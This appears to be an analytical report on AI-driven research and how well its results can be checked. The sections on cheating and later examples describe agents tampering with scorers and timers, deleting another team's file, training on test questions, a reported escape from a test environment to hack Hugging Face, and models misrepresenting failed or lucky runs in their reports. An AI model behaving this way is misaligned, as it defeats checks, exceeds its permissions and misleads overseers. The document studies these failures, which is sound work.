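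In another example, closer to kernel optimization, De Moura wrote a simple three-line program, and an AI model produced 70 lines containing an optimized version and a proof that the two programs always give the same result. A PyTorch program could serve as the specification for a GPU kernel in the same way, except that two correct kernels may round differently.

The proof would therefore have to establish that their outputs always agree within a tolerance. Lin and colleagues set their tolerance by running the reference program on random inputs and adding a 25% margin. A bound that holds for every input can be far looser. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, one addition can be off by up to 0.4%. For a sum of 4,096 positive numbers, the simplest worst-case bound is about 1,600%, which would permit almost any answer. Real errors mostly cancel, and good kernels keep their running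 totals at higher precision, but a proof must also cover the cases where errors don't cancel. LARK's Lean proofs avoid this difficulty by leaving rounding to a separate test.

### Cheating on wider tasks

Agents also cheat outside kernel optimization. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary. One agent, asked to free space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

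OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

These averages can hide a reliable exploit. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. Low rates in ordinary use also don't rule out serious incidents. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

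### Comparison with formal proving

People who accept a formal proof have to trust only the theorem's statement and a small proof kernel, but a test of a GPU kernel's correctness and speed depends on the reference program, the choice of inputs, the tolerance, the compiler, the timing functions and the processor's clock. Some of these may run in the same process as the code under test, which is how submissions could replace the timer. Lean had a similar weakness, and both fields addressed it by moving the final check to a separate process.

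A bad formal proof is also easier to catch later, by rechecking it with a repaired proof kernel. Rerunning an old GPU kernel on better tests may expose a cheat, as Sakana's critics showed, but passing those tests doesn't rule one out. For longer tasks, investigators have to read records of what the agent did. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model for this and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds, because the model may miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat it reported, but it also warns that others may have gone undetected.

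A fix to Lean protects every user, but each kernel benchmark has its own testing program, so fixing one doesn't protect the others. The more compute-intensive defences also slow down every later evaluation. In both fields, people have to fix faulty specifications one at a time.

Lean's loopholes are more likely to all be fixed than those in GPU kernel tests because Lean's proof kernel has one well-defined job, although the soundness bugs of summer 2026 show that some loopholes remained. For GPU kernels, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits appear after each round of repairs and are often harder to detect. New processors and programming tools will probably add more. The low cheating rates that Gray Swan reports for the newest models are encouraging, but they may reflect training that discourages cheating more than verifiers that prevent it. Further training against a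 flawed verifier could undo that progress.

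## Searching for algorithms, architectures and training recipes

A faster GPU kernel does the same calculation in less time, but researchers can often save more by changing the calculation itself, for example with an algorithm that multiplies matrices in fewer steps or a model design that learns more from the same data. AI systems now search for such changes. A program can check some of them exactly, but the evidence for most comes from training runs, whose scores vary and may not carry over to larger models.

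### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for programs that score well on a task. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a verifier that scores any candidate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model "mutates" some of the better programs in a population into new candidates, the verifier scores these, and the best become material for later rounds. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast Gemini model supplies a wide range of ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, deeper ones.

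AlphaEvolve's best-known early result concerns matrix multiplication. The textbook method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. It started from the skeleton of a program that searches for such methods numerically and improved it through 15 mutations, and the improved program then found the 48 products. A computer can check the result exactly by expanding the formulas and confirming that all 16 entries of the product are right for every input.

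The developers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution for about 75% of them and beat it for 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. Anyone can check it by computing the 175,528 distances between pairs of spheres.

Most of these experiments took only hours to set up, but writing a good verifier can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

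When Google uses AlphaEvolve on its own systems, the verifier measures something the company pays for. One program AlphaEvolve wrote helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another made a GPU-style kernel 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time.

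Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports later results, including a circuit in the next generation of TPUs and a better cache management policy, which AlphaEvolve found in two days. A similar effort had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. That gain is far larger than Google's 1%, but we don't know how well tuned Klarna's original code was, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain a good engineer would have found.

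### The exponent of matrix multiplication

For very large matrices, theorists describe the difficulty of multiplication with an exponent ω, the smallest number for which some algorithm multiplies two n × n matrices in about n^ω operations. The textbook method gives an upper bound of 3 on ω, and Strassen's gives log₂ 7, or about 2.807. AlphaEvolve's method, applied recursively to blocks of a larger matrix, gives log₄ 48, or about 2.792. Theoretical work had lowered the bound to 2.371339 by 2024.

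In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the upper bound on ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Their approach turns the question into a numerical optimization problem in which any parameters that satisfy the constraints prove an upper bound on ω. This is close to ideal for automatic search because the check is exact and the score is continuous.

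The researchers reformulated the problem so that they could optimize seven million parameters instead of about 25,000. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that improves the score, then lowered the bound on the exponent by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve improved the optimization program and brought the total reduction to 0.000162, so about 60% of the gain came before AlphaEvolve was used. For matrices with a million rows, the new exponent reduces the number of operations by about 0.2%, all else being equal.

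The record lasted about two months. In October, OpenAI's model proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers (Computational Complexity, *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, 2026). On November 24, OpenAI proved a matching lower bound, so ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that this refutes the old conjecture that ω = 2, under which multiplying two large matrices would take barely longer than writing out their entries.

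OpenAI's October reduction was about 750 times as large as the one in August. AlphaEvolve had a nearly perfect metric to optimize, but the metric only rewarded better parameters within a method that people had been refining for 40 years. A search like this can run out of improvements within its framework without any sign in the scores that a better framework exists.

### Fourier transforms and integer multiplication

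The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and since 1965 computers have calculated it with the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, in about n log n operations for n samples. The FFT also speeds up multiplying long numbers. *What AI math is like* (2026) illustrates this with 1,234 × 5,678. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the products in each column. The column sums are 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns them into 7,006,652. Transforming both lists of digits, multiplying the results position by position and transforming back gives the same column sums, and is faster for long numbers.

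In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an algorithm that multiplies two n-bit numbers in about n log n operations, which most experts believed was optimal. OpenAI's October algorithm needs about n (log n)^(1−κ), where κ is a tiny positive number. It uses Fourier transforms whose length is a product of different primes, so each one splits into small transforms along the dimensions of a grid. The algorithm does steps from many dimensions together rather than finishing one dimension at a time, and each group of simultaneous steps forms a Walsh transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform. It is faster because it calculates a large batch of Walsh transforms with slightly fewer operations than they would take separately.

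The proposed integer multiplication algorithm takes on the order of n(log n)^(1−κ) operations, so a larger κ means a greater saving over an n log n algorithm. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) gives κ as 2⁻¹⁸² for the first version. Outsiders later checked the result in Lean and, according to Computational Complexity, raised κ to 2^(−14.38), or about 0.00005. For numbers a trillion bits long, that would still save only 0.017% of the operations, even if the new algorithm were otherwise as efficient as the n log n one.

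Harvey nevertheless calls the improvement enormous. Earlier advances had removed factors smaller than log log n, and any fixed power of log n, however small, eventually grows much larger than log log n. Harvey found the argument plausible but didn't check it in detail. After two weeks of work, with Claude explaining the paper, Harvey had understood only a small part of it.

OpenAI's first improvement to the Fourier transform was similarly slight. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, reports that it lowered the exponent of log n by 10⁻¹³ and sees no practical value in it for now. Seven weeks later OpenAI proved, with both an algorithm and a lower bound, that the transform requires about n√(log n) operations. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that this holds in a model of computation where each operation forms a weighted sum of two numbers, with any weights.

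### Why fewer operations need not save time

Reducing the number of operations from n log n to n√(log n) gives only a limited speedup at practical sizes. When n is one million, the number falls by a factor of log n / √(log n), or roughly 20 / 4.5. By Maier's calculation, even a perfect implementation would therefore be at most four to five times as fast. The actual speedup would probably be far smaller, because the count leaves out moving data to and from memory, which takes up most of the time in real FFT programs. The weights may also be so large or sensitive that ordinary rounding would spoil the result.

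A bound such as n^2.25 also leaves out a constant factor. For matrices with 4,096 rows, n³ is 512 times as large as n^2.25, so an algorithm with the lower bound could greatly speed up AI training if its constant were close to the textbook method's. If its constant were a trillion times larger, it would be faster only for matrices with more than 10¹⁶ rows. Theorists call such algorithms galactic, and according to *What AI math is like*, most, though not all, of AI's recent algorithms are galactic.

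Graphics processors make it even harder for a new matrix multiplication algorithm to save time, because they have special circuits for the textbook method. AlphaEvolve's less famous results at Google did save computing time, because its verifier measured performance on the systems Google uses. OpenAI's theorems are exact, but they are not about performance on real systems.

### Speedruns and autoresearch

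No theorem determines which training recipe produces the best language model, so researchers have to test them. Testing on small models takes relatively little compute. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, participants train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Within a year, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three, with changes including new optimizers and better use of the hardware.

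*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned this history into 19 tasks. In each, an agent receives the training script of one record and has to reproduce the next improvement, with or without hints, which range from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. The reasoning models of early 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. Models have improved greatly since then, but the result shows that implementing a known idea can itself be hard.

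In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent look for new improvements. His system, autoresearch, worked on nanochat, Karpathy's own code for training small language models. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* describes its rules:

- Every trial trains a model for exactly five minutes, so that results stay comparable.
- The agent may edit only the training script and can't touch the data or the scoring.
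- It keeps a change if the score improves and discards it otherwise.
- It reads the record of earlier trials before deciding what to try next.

Over about two days the agent ran some 700 experiments and kept 20 changes. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent searched on a 12-layer model and that the changes also worked on a 24-layer one. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Fortune (2026) notes that the larger model was still fairly small. Karpathy had already tuned nanochat by hand, which makes the gain more impressive than one over a poorly tuned baseline.

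### Architectures, optimizers and post-training

Automatic searches for better model designs began well before language models could run experiments. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) used an evolutionary program to mutate the code of a transformer, the standard design for language models. The search led to two simple changes, one of which squares the output of a common function inside the network. At 500 million parameters, the new design needed a quarter of the baseline's computation to reach the same accuracy. At 1.9 billion, it needed a third of the computation to match the baseline's performance on a set of language tasks.

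Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched through programs for a better optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Programs that did well on the small search tasks often did worse on real ones, so the researchers tested the best programs on progressively larger tasks. The optimizer they chose, Lion, needs less memory than AdamW, the usual choice, and cut the computation needed to train one image model by up to a factor of five.

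Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions, is harder to automate because there are more ways to do it and more ways to cheat. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank and colleagues gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to improve small models with up to four billion parameters. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained, though the developers had far more time and computation. Some agents trained on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training one. The strongest current agents would probably do better than these results from early 2026.

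### The best of a thousand noisy scores

The score of a training run depends partly on luck, so a search that tries many changes and keeps the highest-scoring ones will select lucky runs as well as good ideas.

Suppose that 1,000 changes to a training recipe all have no effect. Their scores will still differ by chance, and if they follow a normal distribution, the best will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The best of ten would be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. If training times for identical runs have a standard deviation of 1%, the best of 1,000 useless changes will look about 3.2% faster.

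In practice, some changes help. Suppose the standard deviation of their true effects is half that of the noise. The best-looking of 1,000 candidates then appears 3.6 noise standard deviations better than average, but its true advantage is only about 0.7. An exact verifier would have found a candidate with an advantage of 1.6. The search still finds something useful, but noise removes more than half of the possible gain.

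Karpathy's search had the same problem. If none of the 700 changes had any effect, and the agent kept every run that beat the best score so far, the first trial would have a 1/2 chance of beating the starting score, the second a 1/3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Over 700 trials, the agent would keep about six changes on average. Some of the 20 changes it did keep may therefore have been lucky.

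The test on the larger model is better evidence because it was not used to select the changes. It shows that the 20 changes help together, but not which of them matter. Repeating the most promising runs before accepting their changes would help guard against noise and take little extra compute. Ten extra runs for each of the best 20 candidates would have added 200 runs to Karpathy's 700 and reduced the noise in their scores by about two-thirds.

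### How many runs a small gain takes

Even for a single change, showing that it works can take many runs. The usual formula for comparing two versions is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where n is the number of runs of each version and d is the true gain in standard deviations. The number 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. For a gain of half a standard deviation, n is 2 × 7.85 / 0.25, or about 63.

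| True gain, in standard deviations | Runs of each version | Time for both versions at five minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.7 hours |
| 0.5 | 63 | 10.5 hours |
| 0.25 | 252 | 42 hours |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 11 days |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. This matters because mature training recipes improve mostly through many small gains. Testing each of Karpathy's 700 ideas 63 times would have taken one graphics processor about five months.

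The 5% limit also applies to only one comparison at a time. Among 1,000 useless changes, about 25 would appear to help. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm across all 1,000 at 5% takes a stricter threshold, which raises the number of runs required from 63 to 192. A search can sensibly save runs by dropping bad ideas after one or two, but it will also drop many ideas with small real benefits.

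Timing a GPU kernel 150 times is a similar precaution and takes a fraction of a second, whereas each repetition in training research requires another training run.

### Small runs as proxies for large ones

Repeating a small trial reduces noise but can't show whether the result holds for larger models. Suppose that the error of recipe A is 2.0 × C^(−0.05) and that of recipe B is 2.1 × C^(−0.06), where C is the amount of computation relative to a small trial. At C = 1, A is better, so a search that uses only small trials will reject B however many it runs. But B's error falls faster, and B becomes the better recipe at about 130 times the computation. Running both at C = 10 as well would show the gap shrinking from 0.10 to 0.05, which is why AI companies fit curves to results from several sizes.

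Small training runs are a good filter for ideas to try at larger scale, but they sometimes mislead. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets at several sizes. They ranked the datasets by the results of models with 150 million parameters, then checked the ranking against models about seven times larger, with one billion. About 80% of the pairwise comparisons still held, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

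A proxy can also rank methods correctly but misestimate the size of the gain. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers after carefully tuning each. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues also found that many earlier claims of larger speedups came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. If the decline continued, the advantage would be negligible in the largest models, but they didn't test models large enough to tell.

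Gains from small trials can carry over to larger models, as they did for Primer and for Karpathy's 20 changes. But all of these tests used models at most a small fraction of the size of the leading ones, and most of the evidence beyond that size is inside AI companies.

### The cost of one check

Maier reports that a blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt and rechecked OpenAI's Lean proof about the Fourier transform in about four hours on one Apple M1 Max computer. A full-scale training run takes far more computation. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the largest runs. A run of that size takes about 70 million processor-hours on H100 processors working at 40% of their maximum speed. The table assumes that a processor-hour costs $2 and that testing for a gain of half a standard deviation takes 63 runs of each version.

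| Check | Computation | Cost of one | Cost of 126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof about the Fourier transform | Four hours on one Apple computer | A few dollars at most | One is enough |
| Trial in autoresearch | Five minutes on one processor | $0.17 | $21 |
| Training the larger nanochat model | Two hours on eight processors | $32 | $4,000 |
| Pretraining with 10²⁶ operations | 70 million processor-hours | $140 million | $18 billion |

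The full-scale run costs tens of millions of times as much as the Lean check and provides weaker evidence, because it is a single noisy measurement. Even at nanochat's size, properly testing one small improvement costs more than the $100 to $1,000 that Leech and colleagues estimate OpenAI's model needed to find an average theorem. In training research, checking an idea usually costs more than finding it, whereas the opposite is true in mathematics.

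However, AI companies can test ideas at full scale without paying for a separate run for each one, because they train new large models anyway and can include several changes that did well in smaller runs. If the model's error matches the value predicted from those runs, the company has confirmed that the changes work together at full scale. It still doesn't know which ones helped, and if the error is higher than predicted, it has to look for the cause with small runs that may not reproduce the problem.

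## Parts of AI research that have no cheap verifier

Some parts of AI research can't be scored automatically, however much money is spent. A pretraining run ends with a score even if it costs $140 million, but no program can determine whether a question was worth asking, whether an experiment could have settled it, what the result means, or whether a model is safe to release.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Experts reliably agree on whether someone has completed a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy one. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, though few people could write down the rule they use. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because asking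 more people doesn't correct the error.

### What each stage lacks

The researcher who suspects that sparse attention would save computation has no quick way to check whether this question was a good one to choose. They find out months later, or years later if the test is whether other people adopt the method. Nobody finds out how the rejected questions would have turned out.

An experiment's design has no specification to check it against. The question "Does sparse attention work?" leaves open which model size and data to use and how carefully to tune the standard-attention baseline. A program can check that the code implements the chosen design, but the code would pass that check even if the design used a badly tuned baseline.

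Researchers have no agreed standard for interpreting the result. If the sparse model makes slightly more errors with half the computation, one expert may call it a success and another may want to see a larger model first. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, measured this kind of disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. If each committee accepts 25% of the papers and they disagree on 25%, each accepts 12.5% that the other rejects, which is half of its acceptances.

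A judgement that a model is safe is hard to verify. For example, the claim "the model will not deceive its users" has no precise definition and covers situations that developers can't safely create, and experts disagree about how much evidence is enough to support it.

Mathematics has no verifier for whether a question is worth answering either. But a proved theorem is true even if nobody needed it, while a badly designed experiment can leave people believing something false.

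### The dispute over checking and producing

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes a common assumption in plans to delegate research to AI, that checking work is generally easier than producing it. In his example, writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can just print one word and stop, but no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Critics replied that this compares writing one program of your choice with judging any program. A customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program whose behavior is unclear, or require a proof that it halts. Similarly, a product of two large primes is easy to make but hard to recognize as one, unless the maker also supplies the primes.

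That reply works if the producer is trying to be understood. Wentworth's argument is stronger when the producer is trying to get something past the checker, as a model does when its training rewards passing. The checker then has to judge every possible submission correctly, because the producer needs only one that the checker gets wrong. The critics answered that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. A security hole in a program may take months to find, but others can verify it quickly from a description. One AI system could therefore look for flaws in another's work, and people would only have to confirm them.

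However, confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left. People also usually wouldn't notice a flaw that nobody can confirm, so the shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. The two sides are partly talking about different claims. One example is enough to prove that a work contains a mistake, but proving that it contains none requires checking everything in it. A Lean proof makes the second claim checkable, while a paper about an experiment comes with nothing equivalent.

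### One paper as an example

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call shadow evaluations, in which they gave the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional processors for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers. The paper on TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables, scored 1 out of 6 overall, and its reviewer reported the highest possible confidence. The other paper scored 2.

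Parts of such a paper are easy to check. A program can rerun the code and compare the numbers. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The main weakness was that the agents rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented these negative results as findings. A reader who is told about the small dataset can confirm the problem in minutes, as Wentworth's critics would predict. The agents' own AI reviewers also found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised.

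But sending the work back didn't help. Over dozens of revisions, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents had given up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither spent half of its budget for model use. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

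Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The papers were also bad, which made the verdicts easy. It is less clear whether a reviewer could find the mistake in a paper that looked good. Only people who had spent months on the same problem could judge even these two bad papers with full confidence.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured two parts of research taste, designing experiments and interpreting results. Its eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and making models resist hostile prompts. To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model under test describe each experiment in words, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on one H100 processor and reported the score. The model then proposed another experiment, and the process repeated until it had used 40 processor-hours.

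Twenty-four recruited experts, at least two for each task, worked under the same limits with the same coding agent and no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach its final score and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it matched the experts' final score after about 17 of the 40 hours. An attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

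The quality of the final result, relative to the experts' best, has grown much more slowly. It has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows over time. If an expert spends the last 20 hours raising a score from 95 to 100, a model that reaches 100 in half the time has doubled its multiplier without getting a better result.

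Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 submissions by novelty. Most of the better ones combined published methods, a few modified one, and none contained a new component. None of the experts' submissions did either; 20% were standard recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. Forty hours on one processor may be too little time and compute to invent a new component, in which case TasteVal can't measure whether models are worse than experts at doing so.

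The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling whether a result was real or noise. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn read, the experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated a run.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on the work its employees do. In the first full round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research project planning. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt. People graded the results against a rubric listing what acceptable work must do.

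*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% of the rubric, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The code had no errors and would have passed a test suite.

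Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a second round in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data center. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

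A model can average 82% and still have a success rate of zero, because an employee's work has to meet every requirement. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65%, it would do so about 1% of the time. By the same arithmetic, success rates could rise quickly once the averages get close to 100%. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

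### Why the two tests disagree

TasteVal might suggest that models have overtaken experts at research, while Epoch's reports might suggest that they can't yet do a junior researcher's job. Epoch's November round used newer models than TasteVal did, so the age of the models doesn't explain the difference.

| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Fixed in advance | Partly for the model to define |
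| Feedback | A score after each experiment | No score |
| Attempts | As many experiments as fit into 40 processor-hours | One |
| Comparison | Best expert attempt with the same compute | Work that Epoch would accept from an employee |
| Measure | Compute needed to reach the same score | Share of the rubric met |

The feedback probably matters most. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to score, usually in under ten minutes and with little noise, so a model with mediocre judgement can correct itself by trying things. When they hid the score on four of the tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5.

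With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had been able to see their scores. Even so, a loss of about half is much less than one would expect if the models depended entirely on the score. In almost every run the models built their own substitute test, and Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test. The two models lost similar proportions, so there is no evidence that models are improving more slowly at tasks without a score. But the models still knew which problem to solve and that a hidden score existed, information that much of Epoch's work doesn't provide.

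### Rubrics and model judges

Where no verifier exists, researchers use substitutes such as rubrics, which make graders more consistent by replacing one large judgement with many small ones. A rubric can mislead if the easy items outnumber the important ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments, and a rubric may give similar credit for both skills. Epoch's rubrics need a human grader, so they can't supply millions of training rewards.

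Language models can stand in for a verifier if their judgements are good enough. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026; unrelated to TasteVal) tested this with pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, experienced safety researchers scored them, and models predicted which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

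| Judgement | Agreement with other researchers' preferences |
|---|---|
| Researchers, before discussing the proposals | 53% |
| Researchers, after discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
| Researchers, on the final 92 pairs | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, on the final 92 pairs | 60% |

Experienced researchers who read the same proposals agreed barely more often than chance until they discussed them. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the text. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, so the 77% describes the easier comparisons. Most models did about as well as guessing, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is roughly ten points, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is uncertain. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On pairs that answered the same question,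 models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal stuck to that question.

A judge that is right 60% of the time could still be useful in training if its errors were random, but model judges make systematic errors. In Epoch's November round, models rated their own output above better work by people. A model trained on its own judgments would therefore be rewarded for continuing to produce the same kind of output.

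The AI Scientist's developers built an automatic reviewer from OpenAI's o4-mini that scores papers according to the NeurIPS guidelines. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that its verdicts match average expert opinion, though the comparison used different sets of papers. Matching expert opinion is a modest standard because the NeurIPS committees often disagreed with each other.

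*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) used AI reviewers to assess five papers for which an agent had also chosen the question. The reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference level, with low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had compared these reviewers with human ones. Changing the one or two sentences that described the research area changed the kind of research the agent produced, so people still had considerable influence over its choice of question.

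### Predicting and replicating results

A researcher with good taste can often predict how an experiment will turn out and so avoid running it. This skill can be tested exactly on experiments that have already been run, because their scores are known. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and had them predict each score. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by the size of that average change.

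A forecast that simply repeats the previous score has an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because identical experiments give slightly different results. The best models are about halfway between the two, and if the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. This improvement is far slower than the growth of the compute multiplier, so better prediction is unlikely to be the main cause of that growth.

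AI companies could also use this test for training. Their records contain the results of many experiments, including failed ones, and checking a prediction against a recorded result requires no new training run. But the records cover only experiments that somebody thought worth running, and a model could become good at predicting scores without learning which ones matter.

Replication tests a model's work against a published paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a demanding version, in which models had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 processor-hours. Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Sol seems to have copied older methods. In its transcript, Fable 5 described some repeated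 runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its report.

Although this task had a score, people still had to read the transcripts to learn that part of the improvement was luck and that the methods were less new than the reports implied. Fable 5 couldn't match the result even when given the text of the original paper, so coming up with ideas wasn't its only difficulty. A successful replication would show that a method works as described, but not whether it was worth inventing.

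### Alignment research with a score

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, contains both kinds of task. One problem that has a score is weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

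The best possible score is the one the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the best possible score is 80, and the student scores 75, the PGR is 0.75.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached a PGR of 0.23. Its automated researchers then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, these were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with a shared forum and access to a server that scored their attempts. Anthropic acknowledges in its technical report that most alignment research has no outcome that can be graded this way.

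The Decoder also reports that the gain disappeared in production. The agents had optimized a score on particular small models and datasets, and a method can recover nearly the whole gap on those without working elsewhere. An automatic search for training recipes can fail in the same way, but a company that wants a faster recipe will discover the failure when it trains its next large model.

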